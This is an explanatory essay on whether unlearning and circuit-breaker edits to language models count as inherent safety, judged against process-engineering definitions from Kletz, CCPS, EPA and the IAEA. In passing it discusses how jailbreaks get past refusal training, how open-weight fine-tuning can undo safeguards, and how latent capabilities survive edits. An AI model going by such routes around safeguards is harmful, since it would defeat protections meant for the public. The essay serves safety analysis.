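# Can editing a language model's internals count as inherent safety, or is it another protective layer?

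## Hazards, safeguards and what a language model stores

In chemical engineering, inherent safety is safety achieved by permanently removing or reducing a hazard rather than controlling it. Some researchers now apply the term to language models. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The WMDP Benchmark* that models have "higher inherent safety" once their developers have trained dangerous knowledge out of them, because a user who gets past the other defences finds nothing to extract. The question of whether the term applies also arises for circuit breakers, a training method that redirects a model's internal activity when it starts to lead towards harmful content.

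Whether editing a language model counts as inherent safety has practical consequences. Unless a hazard has been removed, it needs safeguards that work every time, and somebody has to pay for them, test them and notice when they fail. A developer who believes that an edit has removed a dangerous capability may reasonably let anyone download the model, with no filters or monitoring. If the edit has only made the capability harder to reach, that release is a mistake the developer cannot undo.

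### Hazard, risk and protective layers

*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) uses the standard process safety definition of a hazard as a physical or chemical characteristic that has the potential to harm people, the environment or property. In a tank of flammable liquid, the hazard is the liquid's flammability together with the amount stored. Eliminating a hazard requires changing the material or the conditions of its use. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from that hazard, given who is exposed and what safeguards exist. Moving the tank from the edge of a town to an empty plain reduces the risk but leaves the hazard unchanged.

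A protective layer is a safeguard that an engineer adds while leaving the hazard in place. A dike, an embankment around a tank of flammable liquid, is a passive layer because it holds a spill simply by being there. A high-level switch is an active layer. In Hendershot's example, it detects that the tank is about to overflow, shuts the feed valve and stops the pump. A rule that an operator must check the level before each delivery is a procedural layer, and it depends on the operator. All three can work very well, but the tank still holds as much liquid as before. If the switch sticks while the operator is distracted, only the dike is left to limit the spill.

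People who write about AI risk often use "hazard" differently from engineers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare, defines a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm, which includes an attack on a model. The question of inherent safety requires the engineers' sense, because a designer can remove a property of a system but not an event that someone else controls.

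### Flixborough and Kletz's argument

An explosion in June 1974 at the Nypro chemical works in Flixborough, in the east of England, led chemical engineers to think hard about what their tanks contained. That March, staff had found a crack in a reactor that was leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The company removed the reactor and joined its two neighbours with a bypass pipe so that production could continue. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary from Britain's safety regulator, records that nobody produced a drawing of the modification or pressure-tested the pipework after it was installed.

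On 1 June the bypass ruptured. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, 10 to 15 tonnes of cyclohexane escaped at 75°C above its normal boiling point, so it vaporised immediately. The cloud reached a fired heater and exploded. Twenty-eight workers died, 18 of them in the control room. It was a Saturday and the main office block was empty. HSE notes that there would have been more casualties on a weekday.

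Murphy and Ackroyd are clear in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the badly engineered pipe was the principal cause. But they add that, even with the same weak pipe, the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable material or kept the cyclohexane below its boiling point, or if the control room had been further away.

Trevor Kletz, then technical safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, contributed to a government enquiry into the wider implications of the disaster. *Trevor Kletz*, by Flavell-While, reports his observation that the Flixborough process was very inefficient. A process that converts little of its raw material on each pass has to keep a lot of it in circulation. With a better conversion rate, the plant could have held less material (a smaller "inventory", in engineers' terms), so less could have escaped when the pipe failed.

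Kletz presented the argument in a lecture on 14 December 1977 and published it on 6 May 1978 under the title "What you don't have, can't leak", according to *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012). Kletz asked whether plants really needed large quantities of flammable or toxic materials, whether less hazardous ones would do, and whether processes had to run at such high temperatures and pressures. The proposal was more modest than the title suggests. In the passage that AIChE reprints, Kletz rejects any ban on large inventories, expects that alternatives will often be impossible, and trusts good design and operation to control the inventories that remain. Kletz complained that designers had "given no conscious thought to the size of the inventory" and had accepted whatever amount the process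 required, then added safeguards.

Applied to language models, the slogan would be that a model cannot output information it does not contain. Whether anyone can remove information from a trained model depends on what the model stores, and it does not hold information the way a tank holds liquid.

### Weights and representations

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units in layers, where each layer passes numbers on to the next. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units. In the simplest case a layer computes

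h′ = f(Wh)

where h is the list of numbers that arrives from the layer before, W is the table of this layer's weights, f is a fixed function and h′ is the list that goes on to the next layer. The weights stay the same whatever text the model is processing. The lists h and h′ are representations: patterns of activity that arise while the model processes a particular text. A question about bread and a question about nerve gas pass through the same weights and produce different representations.

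Changing a model's internal activity for every future text therefore requires changing its weights. A representation-level edit does this by training the weights so that the representations linked to harmful content change.

Training sets the weights in stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with a broad range of facts and skills that nobody entered by hand. If the training text included virology papers, the model will have learned some virology, but the weights contain no labelled entry for it that a developer could look up and delete.

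Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more selective set of material to adapt the model to a task or change how it behaves. It costs far less than pretraining and can need very little data. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from stronger models.

Refusal training means fine-tuning a model to decline harmful requests, for instance by rewarding refusals and penalising compliance. In 2024, Li and colleagues called it the primary safeguard against misuse, but noted that people can bypass it with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get an answer anyway. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced initiative that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models.

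### Who holds the weights

Many developers keep the weights of their best models on their own machines. Users send text and get text back. The developer can screen requests, block an answer, close an account, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' data to another company, and a small team can adapt it to a language that the large developers neglect. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. But filters that run on the developer's servers do not cover downloaded copies, and people who hold the weights can fine-tune them as they like, including to undo refusal training.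 A hosting site can take the files down, but existing copies remain, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

A closed model may not stay closed, because someone could steal its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they reported research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

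### From training data to outside filters

Safeguards for a language model can act at several points, from the training data, through the weights, to equipment outside the model. The table lists them in that order and shows whether a downloaded copy of the model includes each one.

| Where the safeguard acts | What the developer does | In a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves hazardous material out before pretraining | Yes, as an effect on the weights |
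| Weights: behaviour | Trains the model to refuse, and to withstand known jailbreaks | Yes |
| Weights: knowledge and representations | Trains the finished model to lose particular knowledge (unlearning), or edits its representations | Yes |
| The running model | Monitors internal activity for signs of harmful use | Only if the user sets it up |
| Outside the model | Filters requests and answers, watches accounts | Only if the user sets it up |

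Bengio and colleagues group the first three rows as safeguards "baked into the model parameters". They recommend combining these with the outer safeguards, so that if one fails, another is still in place.

A safeguard's place on this line does not determine whether it removes a hazard. Refusal training and unlearning both change the weights, so both are included when someone downloads the model. Refusal training aims to stop a model from using what it knows in certain conversations, while unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. Whether unlearning succeeds has to be measured, which is less straightforward than reading the gauge on a chemical tank.

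### WMDP and attack success rate

The closest thing to a measure of hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues built it at a cost of more than $200,000. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might proceed and what the attacker would need to know, then wrote the questions. At least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

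The questions are a proxy for weapon-making knowledge, because publishing questions that tested it directly would help people make weapons. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or is a component of it, and removed anything sensitive or subject to export control. General textbook biology counts as safe, and a model should keep it.

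Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses blindly scores 25% on average. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four, a score of s per cent means that it knows a fraction (s − 25)/75 of the answers. A drop from 65% to 30% therefore roughly halves the raw score, but the share of answers the model knows falls from about 53% to about 7%. The assumption is crude, since a model can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer, but it gives a fair idea of the scale.

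Li and colleagues argue that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They also argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. This second inference is weaker, because a model that still holds the knowledge but no longer uses it to answer multiple-choice questions also scores about 25%. Evaluators therefore use recovery tests, in which they train an edited model further and measure how much of the removed capability returns.

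Attack success rate measures a model's conduct rather than its knowledge. It is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils when someone tries to get round its safeguards. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) instead describes the rate as a proportion of attempts, and warns that usage varies between studies. The way successes are counted can greatly change the reported rate. Suppose a model fulfils a harmful request on 5% of attempts, each independent of the others. Counted by attempt, the rate is 5%. If the tester makes ten attempts at every request and counts the request as fulfilled when any one of them works, the rate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

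*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on mismatched comparisons like this. The numerator is also a problem, because somebody has to decide whether an answer was harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports no consensus on how to judge success, and notes that people may judge the same content differently across languages and cultures. Some benchmarks, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT, use the same evaluator for every model. This makes scores within each benchmark easier to compare, but the evaluator's mistakes still affect them.

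## What process engineers mean by inherent safety

Trevor Kletz had been arguing for inherently safer plants for over a decade when nuclear engineers looked for a definition of inherent safety. They found none in his 1985 book on the subject, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). The lack of a definition did little harm while inherent safety was advice from one engineer to another, but it became awkward once politicians wanted to make inherent safety compulsory.

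*Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010) traces proposals to write inherently safer technology into US chemical safety and security law back to the early 1990s. None had become federal regulation, partly because people disagreed about what the term covered. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an arm of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, wrote the definition for the US Department of Homeland Security, which worried mainly about terrorists releasing toxic chemicals. CCPS took its drafts through three workshops, and one draft drew more than 150 written comments.

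### The 2010 definition

According to CCPS, inherently safer technology "permanently eliminates or reduces hazards to avoid or reduce the consequences of incidents". Engineers distinguish a hazard from the risk it poses, so a measure that only lowers the risk does not qualify. The word "permanently" excludes temporary reductions, such as when a plant runs down its stock before an inspection and refills afterwards.

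Under the rest of the CCPS definition, a technology can be inherently safer only in comparison with a different technology, and only with respect to named hazards, a given location and a given population. An engineer may say, for example, that one technology is inherently safer than another with respect to the acute toxicity and flammability of its vapour. The first technology could still be worse for chronic toxicity, or more likely to decompose dangerously. Workers who handle a chemical and residents who live a few miles away may also rank the same two options differently. The inherently safer option may still not be safe enough for society to accept.

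Li and colleagues' claim that unlearning gives a model "higher inherent safety" has roughly the right form. They compare the model with the same model before training removed its dangerous knowledge, and that knowledge is the hazard. A developer who only called a model inherently safe would leave out both the comparison and the hazard.

Because a change can reduce one hazard and increase another, CCPS wants engineers to consider the whole life of a process, from raw materials to demolition, and to ask whether the change moves risk from one group of people to another. It expects the largest gains early on, before an industry has organised itself around a technology and paid for the equipment. Later changes can be expensive. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cites estimates of $50 million to $900 million to modify or replace one oil refinery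 unit that uses hydrogen fluoride, a very toxic catalyst.

In its definition, CCPS also concedes that there is "no clear boundary" between inherently safer technology and other safety measures. It describes the options for safe design and operation as a spectrum from inherent through passive and active to procedural measures. Much of the later argument about the term concerns this lack of a clear boundary.

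### Minimise, substitute, moderate, simplify

Engineers usually group inherently safer options under four verbs: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify. EPA uses the same four in its legal definition, which appears in eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994).

Minimising means keeping less of the hazardous material. A checklist from CCPS (2019) has engineers check whether deliveries could arrive just in time, whether the plant could make a dangerous ingredient on site from less dangerous ones, and whether two stages could connect directly, without a storage tank between them. Reactors offer the most scope because many reactions are slow, and a slow reaction requires a lot of material to be in the reactor at once. Smaller quantities also need smaller equipment, so companies have often minimised to save money and made their plants safer as well.

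Substitution replaces a material with a less hazardous one. Some refineries use sulphuric acid, ionic liquids or solid catalysts instead of hydrogen fluoride, which EPA describes in the Federal Register as lethal at 30 parts per million. Sulphuric acid is still hazardous, but the comparison here is about toxic clouds, which it does not readily form.

An engineer who cannot replace a material may still be able to moderate it, which means using it cooler, at lower pressure, or diluted, so that it can do less harm. Running the Flixborough process below the boiling point of cyclohexane would have been an example of moderation.

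CCPS describes the aim of simplifying as a process with less potential for human error, equipment failure or intentional harm. An early draft mentioned only human error and mechanical failure. Adding intentional harm suits a definition funded by a security department, and it makes the definition more useful for language models, where much of the concern is about deliberate misuse.

Hendershot, who led the discussion of the drafts at the CCPS workshops, complained in 2010 of a growing fixation on just one of the four strategies, substitution.

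### First-order and second-order design

CCPS also grades designs by how much of the hazard they leave. First-order design eliminates a particular hazard completely. In CCPS's example, painting a room with water-based paint instead of paint that contains a flammable solvent eliminates the danger of the solvent catching fire or giving off toxic fumes. This holds whether or not anyone opens a window. The grade applies only to those hazards, and others may increase, decrease or stay the same.

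Second-order design makes a hazard smaller or less likely to cause an accident through the equipment itself, rather than through add-on safety devices. For example, a manufacturer can make the explosive TNT in large batch reactors that hold thousands of gallons or in small continuous reactors that hold a few. The TNT is equally explosive in both, but the most that can explode inside a 3-gallon reactor is a thousandth of the amount in a 3,000-gallon one.

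CCPS's other second-order example is less clear-cut. In some processes, adding too much raw material to a vessel can set off a runaway reaction, which produces heat faster than the vessel can lose it. An engineer can supply the vessel from a feed tank that holds exactly the amount the process needs, so the operator can empty the whole tank without adding too much.

The feed tank limits a quantity, and so does a policy of filling a tank to less than its capacity, which EPA classes as a procedural measure in the Federal Register. A tired or hurried operator can break the policy, whereas the feed tank runs out. Somebody could still refill the feed tank and empty it a second time, so the design makes the accident less likely but not impossible.

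CCPS thinks it unlikely that engineers will ever manage all of a technology's hazards through inherent safety alone, so it expects every plant to need protective layers too. It adds that the principles of inherent safety can make those layers more reliable. For example, an alarm with fewer parts has fewer ways to fail. It is still a protective layer, though an engineer might reasonably call it inherently more reliable.

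### Passive, active and procedural measures

EPA sorts the remaining measures by what they need to function. Under the definitions in the eCFR, passive measures are design features that reduce a hazard's frequency or consequences without human, mechanical or other energy input. EPA's examples are dikes, berms, blast walls and the design of pressure vessels. Active measures, such as alarms and automatic shutdown systems, use mechanical or other energy to detect and respond to process deviations. Procedural measures include operating procedures, training and emergency response.

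A 2024 EPA rule requires refineries and chemical manufacturers to consider these classes in order, starting with inherently safer designs, then passive, active and procedural measures, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. In February 2026, EPA proposed keeping this requirement only for new processes. According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, the agency reasoned that layers reduce the risk but don't change the nature of the hazard, so a failed device or a human error can still lead to a release.

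That order expresses a preference about where safety should come from. It does not rank options by the risk that remains, so calling something a protective layer is not a criticism. In a 2010 conference abstract that CCPS reprints, the engineering consultant Jatin Shah argued that good safeguards can bring the risk of a more hazardous option down to the level of an inherently safer one, or lower, though at more cost and with more oversight. One of Shah's examples is air travel. An airliner carries far more fuel than a car, travels much faster and cannot pull over when an engine fails, but flying is safer per mile because airlines and regulators work hard on maintenance, training and traffic control.

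The IAEA sorts passive measures into four categories according to how self-contained they are. The first covers barriers in which nothing moves, such as the metal cladding around nuclear fuel. In the second and third, natural forces move a fluid or a valve. The fourth needs a signal to start it, after which gravity or stored energy drives it. The agency warns that passive devices in any category can fail through structural faults or "willful human interference", and it warns against treating passive safety as another name for inherent safety.

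### How broad is the term?

Kletz distinguished inherently safer designs, which avoid hazards, from conventional designs, which keep them and add equipment to control them. CCPS quotes a version of this distinction from his 1998 handbook and another from a February 2010 message, in which he named the main means of avoiding hazards as less hazardous material and fewer hazardous operations.

Some people define inherent safety more broadly. Murphy and Ackroyd (2024), in *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, endorse Kletz's contrast but count a greater distance between the plant and its control room among the principles of inherent safety. Moving the control room at Flixborough would not have reduced the amount of cyclohexane in the plant. Contra Costa County in California, which has required some plants to consider inherently safer systems since 1999, includes layouts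 and even procedures in its definition, provided the plant modifies its process rather than just adding external layers. EPA's definition, which does not mention permanence, covers any measure that minimises, substitutes, moderates or simplifies to make releases less likely or less severe.

CCPS's definition of inherently safer technology became looser during drafting. In the February 2010 draft, such technology reduces or eliminates hazards "permanently and inseparably", in contrast to added-on protective equipment, and gradually shades into a wider field with its own term, "safer design". The final definition drops "inseparably", the contrast and the separate term, but still describes a spectrum with no clear boundary. The accompanying discussion keeps "inseparably" and the contrast, and CCPS considers it essential to read the definition and discussion together.

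The spectrum covers safe design in general, with inherently safer options at one end. The lack of a sharp boundary does not make the other options, such as a dike, weak forms of inherent safety. Kletz evidently did not think CCPS had abandoned the idea. After reading the final draft, he called it "far better than I expected" and hoped that senators who wanted to make inherent safety compulsory would now understand its limitations as well as its strengths.

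How broadly the term is defined matters most when somebody gets credit for using it. If a law required inherently safer design and defined it broadly, a company might comply by rewriting a procedure. A narrow definition would prevent that but would leave some companies with no feasible way to comply.

Nuclear engineers use a narrower definition than Kletz's. The IAEA defines an inherent safety characteristic as safety achieved by eliminating a specified hazard through the choice of material and design concept. For example, a plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire. The agency calls such safety deterministic rather than probabilistic because no failure or change in the plant's physical configuration can make the hazard dangerous again.

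The same document advises against calling a whole reactor or power plant inherently safe. A reactor contains radioactive fission products, which go on producing heat after shutdown, and its power can surge suddenly. High pressures and chemical reactions are also hazards. A designer would have to eliminate all of these to justify the unqualified phrase, and the agency thought that impossible at any practical size. It also wanted its definitions to pass a "sanity test", meaning that nobody could have used them to call Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe on the information available before the accidents. The IAEA's 2023 *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* repeats the advice against the unqualified phrase.

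Both CCPS and the IAEA require anyone who claims inherent safety to name the hazard, but they disagree about whether reducing the hazard counts. The small TNT reactor is inherently safer by CCPS's definition, but by the IAEA's it has no inherent safety against explosion, because a few gallons of TNT can still explode. The IAEA's usage is hard to abuse, but under it a designer gets no credit for making a hazard a thousand times smaller. CCPS gives that credit, which leads to arguments about how much reduction is enough, and engineers have no agreed measure for settling them.

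### Four tests

These bodies' definitions contain four requirements that can serve as tests for a new kind of measure, such as an edit to a language model's weights. None of the bodies offers a checklist for judging new measures, so the selection and wording of the tests are an interpretation.

1. The hazard is absent or smaller. This comes from CCPS's central sentence and from Kletz's contrast between avoiding and controlling. One way to apply it is to imagine that every safeguard has failed and ask how much harm the material could then do.
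2. The change is permanent. It lasts without upkeep, and ordinary wear or a change in conditions does not undo it.
3. The safety is inseparable from the design. A company can disconnect an alarm and go on making the same product. Nobody can take the water out of water-based paint and go on painting.
4. Nothing has to act on demand. An alarm must notice the problem and a valve must close. A solvent that is not in the tin has nothing to do. This test draws on EPA's distinction between active and passive measures, and on the IAEA's point that an engineered safeguard can always fail in principle, while an inherent characteristic cannot.

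A measure that passes all four tests counts as inherent safety for a named hazard, compared with a named alternative. A measure that does not reduce the hazard is a protective layer, even if it does well on the other three tests. For example, a reactor wall thick enough to withstand a runaway reaction is permanent, needs no signal, and is inseparable from the reactor. But the reaction inside would be just as violent, so EPA classes the wall as passive rather than inherent.

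A measure can pass these tests by reducing a hazard, as in CCPS's usage. Under the IAEA's usage, the hazard must be absent, so only first-order designs would pass. The tests show what a borderline measure lacks, but they do not provide the clear boundary that CCPS could not find. The table applies them to CCPS's three examples and three harder cases.

| Measure, and what it replaces | Named hazard | Absent or smaller? | Permanent? | Inseparable? | No action on demand? |
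|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-based paint, for solvent-based | Solvent fire | Absent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small TNT reactor, for a large one | Explosion in the reactor | Smaller | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feed tank with the exact amount, for a larger supply | Runaway reaction | Less likely to cause an accident | Yes, while the tank stays the same size | Mostly | Yes |
| Dike, for open ground | Fire after a spill | No | Yes, with some upkeep | No | Partly |
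| Storage with an inhibitor, for storage without | Runaway reaction in the tank | Only while the inhibitor lasts | No | No | No |
| Dynamite, for liquid nitroglycerine | Explosion from a knock | Smaller | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

### A dike, an inhibitor and dynamite

A dike around a tank is a protective layer because it does not change what is in the tank. It could also be removed without interrupting production. It does look more like part of the plant than an alarm does, since it is made of earth or concrete, may outlast the tank, and works during a power cut. It acts on demand only in part, because nothing has to detect the spill or move, but the wall has to hold when the liquid reaches it.

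The inhibitor is harder to classify, because it is inside the material. Styrene, the raw material for polystyrene, can start to react with itself in storage. The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up. Producers therefore dissolve a small amount of inhibitor in the liquid to stop chains of molecules from growing as they begin to form. While enough inhibitor remains, the tank is much safer, and no operator or machine has to respond.

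But the inhibitor gets used up. Somebody has to check how much is left and add more in time, which is a procedural measure with the usual weaknesses. The styrene can also still react, and it has to, because customers buy it for that purpose. When a factory wants polystyrene, it removes or overwhelms the inhibitor and the reaction goes ahead. So a safeguard can be mixed throughout a material and still be a protective layer.

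Dynamite also mixes a hazardous substance with one that makes it less sensitive, but with a different result. Nitroglycerine is a liquid that can explode when dropped or jolted. In the 1860s Alfred Nobel found that a porous, inert earth would soak it up to make a solid that workers could carry and pack into a borehole, and that would normally explode only when they set off a detonator. The earth works without a device and never needs topping up. Compared with the liquid, dynamite is a second-order inherently safer design for the hazard of accidental knocks, and an example of moderation. The protection isn't always permanent, because old or badly stored sticks can sweat nitroglycerine, which is then as sensitive as before.

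Whether a design is inherently safer depends on the hazard. Nobel's original dynamite was about three-quarters nitroglycerine by weight, so a stick keeps most of the explosive energy of the same weight of liquid, which it needs to be useful in a quarry. Dynamite is inherently safer than the liquid for a worker who might drop it, but it offers almost no inherent protection against a person who has a detonator and wants an explosion.

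## What the hazard is in a language model

Whether a language model can be called inherently safe also depends on which hazard the developer has in mind. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) write that their method makes models "intrinsically safer" by removing "intrinsic model hazards", meaning a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. They contrast this with adversarial training, which removes specific vulnerabilities by training a model on known attacks until it withstands them, and with input filters, which reduce exposure to attacks.

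This vocabulary comes from chemical engineering. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines an inherent hazard as one that a system characteristically poses, "such as hazardous materials in a chemical plant", and cites Kletz's "What you don't have, can't leak". Dan Hendrycks also co-wrote the circuit-breakers paper two years later, so it is fair to judge that paper's claim by process engineers' standards.

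### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika break down the risk from a given hazard as follows:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the hazard is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The multiplication signs only mean that the three interact. To reduce the risk from a chemical leak, a company can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build the plant far from towns (exposure) or give workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide by the ability to cope with an accident. That ability is small for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall the copies.

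They then assign each kind of AI safety research to a term. Robustness research reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment, which tries to give models the right goals and conduct, reduces "inherent model hazards". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Hendrycks wrote with three colleagues, had already described alignment as making systems "inherently less hazardous", so Zou and colleagues were placing a new technique in an existing category.

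A method can reduce the hazard term in this equation without being inherent safety in the sense used for chemical plants. Hendrycks and Mazeika count driving more slowly as reducing the hazard of a car crash, and *Risk Decomposition*, a page from Hendrycks's textbook, says the same of putting grit on an icy road. But a process engineer would call a speed limit a procedural measure, because it works only while drivers obey it, and grit works only until it washes away.

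Zou and colleagues also use the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability inconsistently. In the chemical plant, the workers are vulnerable and the chemicals are the hazard. In the circuit-breakers paper, the model is vulnerable and exposed to attacks, but the hazard is what the model could do to people outside. Attacks on the model and harm to people are two different hazards, and the equation is meant for one at a time. If the hazard is the model's ability to produce harmful output, then the public is the vulnerable party, and adversarial training doesn't make the public any less vulnerable. It is more like fitting a better valve at the plant. Even with this correction, Zou and colleagues can still draw the distinction they need between guarding a dangerous ability and removing it.

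### The argument in steps

Zou and colleagues do not set their argument out formally, but it seems to run like this:

1. A hazard is an intrinsic property that has the potential to cause harm.
2. A model's ability to produce harmful output is such a property.
3. The edit removes that ability.
4. So the edit removes a hazard.

The definition of a hazard is close to the one process engineers use, and the conclusion follows if "ability" means the same thing throughout. This is still not enough for inherent safety, because the change must also be permanent, be inseparable from the model, and not need to act on demand.

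Zou and colleagues argue that their edit removes an ability, whereas earlier defences only blocked particular attacks, because the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicited it. A developer who changes the representation therefore need not foresee the attack. This is a good reason to expect the defence to cover untried attacks, but a weaker reason to think that the ability has gone. The paper's wording is also inconsistent on this point. Zou and colleagues write of "removing" the hazard, but also of circumventing the ability and of interrupting the model when it begins to generate a harmful output. A model that has begun to generate such an output presumably still has some of the ability to do so.

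### Phishing emails and styrene

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that nobody can judge harmfulness by looking at the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails somebody a link or attachment that steals information. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The malicious part is in the file, which the model never receives. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Disinformation raises the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

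This is a strong argument against treating a model's safety as something its developer can certify once and for all, but a weaker one against the idea that a model contains hazards. Cyclohexane is flammable whether or not there is a heater nearby. Similarly, the ability to write a persuasive email can be a potentially harmful property of a model, even though most persuasive emails are harmless.

The phishing example shows that the hazardous ability can be the same as the useful one, just as customers buy styrene for the reaction that makes it dangerous. A model could be made inherently safe against phishing, but few people would want the resulting model. Developers sometimes accept the loss of a useful ability. A model cannot detect whether the person in a requested nude image has consented, so many developers have their models refuse all nudity, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile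 tradeoff.

Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions to their rule. Some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is objectionable however it is used, and they put memorised copyrighted text in a similar category. Zou and colleagues similarly limit their claim to "content the model should *never* produce" and to conversations with a single exchange. The two papers largely agree about such content. The hard cases are subjects like virology, where Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general.

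*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that ruling out either kind altogether is unhelpful. That seems right, though it leaves open which measures belong where. Dobbe, writing from the field of system safety, argues that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that a hazard analysis has to include the context of use. CCPS similarly requires a claim of inherent safety to specify a location and a population. A defensible version of the circuit-breakers claim would therefore be narrower than "removing intrinsic model hazards". It would specify what content it covers, that the comparison is with the unedited model, and who will have access.

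### A library with a dangerous manual

Even when the content is specified, "ability to produce harmful output" could mean at least four things. An analogy with a library can help separate them.

Suppose the library owns a manual for making a poison. The director could train the librarian to refuse anyone who asks for it, but the manual would still be on the shelf, and a visitor with a good enough story might still get it. Locking the manual in a cabinet is better because no story will open the lock, but a visitor with a crowbar could still reach it. If the director removes the manual from the cabinet, the crowbar is useless. A visitor who only tries the handle can't tell whether the manual is still inside.

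Refusal training is like training the librarian. An edit to a model's representations could be like either cabinet, and a tester who only sends the model requests may not be able to tell which. The table lists a verdict for each thing the hazard might be, generously assuming that the edit works as its developer intends.

| What the hazard might be | In the library | Does the edit remove it? |
|---|---|---|
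| Stored knowledge | The manual | Yes if it erases the knowledge, no if it only blocks the way to it |
| The ability to use the knowledge | A reader who can follow the manual or fill in its gaps | Only if the model cannot rebuild what it has lost |
| The disposition to comply | The librarian's willingness to fetch the manual | Yes, but refusal training does too |
| The weights as an object | A library that visitors can take home and restock | No |

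If the hazard is stored knowledge, unlearning has a stronger claim to be inherent safety than circuit breakers do. Li and colleagues set out to remove knowledge, while Zou and colleagues set out to stop a kind of output and do not claim to have erased the facts behind it. A model could lose every route from those facts to an answer and still contain them, in which case the edit would be a very effective protective layer.

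*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more formal way to put the difference. It defines a capability as a behaviour that evaluators can measure, and counts it as present in a model M when

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

Here m is the model's score on question q with prompt p, E is the average over many questions and prompts, and τ is a baseline. The score must stay clearly above the baseline even when the wording changes slightly. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which a user can bring out by prompting or by steering the model's internal activity, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. An edited model may score no better than the baseline on any ordinary prompt and still have the latent capability. "Removes the ability" could therefore mean that the capability no longer appears under the tested prompts or that it is absent, and only absence corresponds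 to an empty cabinet.

### The missing page

Now suppose the director leaves the manual on the shelf but tears out one essential page. Whether this removes the hazard depends on who reads the manual. An untrained visitor can't follow it without the page, but a chemist can reconstruct the page from those on either side.

A language model's weights may contain both dangerous information and the ability to work it out. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that this limits what unlearning can do. They distinguish knowledge, which is typically localised information such as a specific fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields. Capabilities are therefore spread more widely through the weights, and a harmful one can arise from pieces that all look harmless. After a developer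 removes a chemical synthesis, for example, the model may reconstruct it from the ordinary chemistry it retains. A model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits may rebuild them from basic programming concepts.

Barez and colleagues make this case in a survey of existing research, and they do not report an experiment in which a model rebuilt a removed capability in this way. How often this happens is unknown and probably depends on the model. A stronger model may be able to rebuild a capability that a weaker one cannot. If so, a deletion that removes a hazard from one model might not remove it from its successor, and developers would have to repeat their tests for each new model.

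The argument also suggests that deletion should work best for information the model can't infer from what remains. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because the developer is removing specific, identifiable data. Once a person's telephone number has been deleted, the model can't reconstruct it from anything else it has learned, whereas a good enough chemist could work out a missing step in a chemical synthesis.

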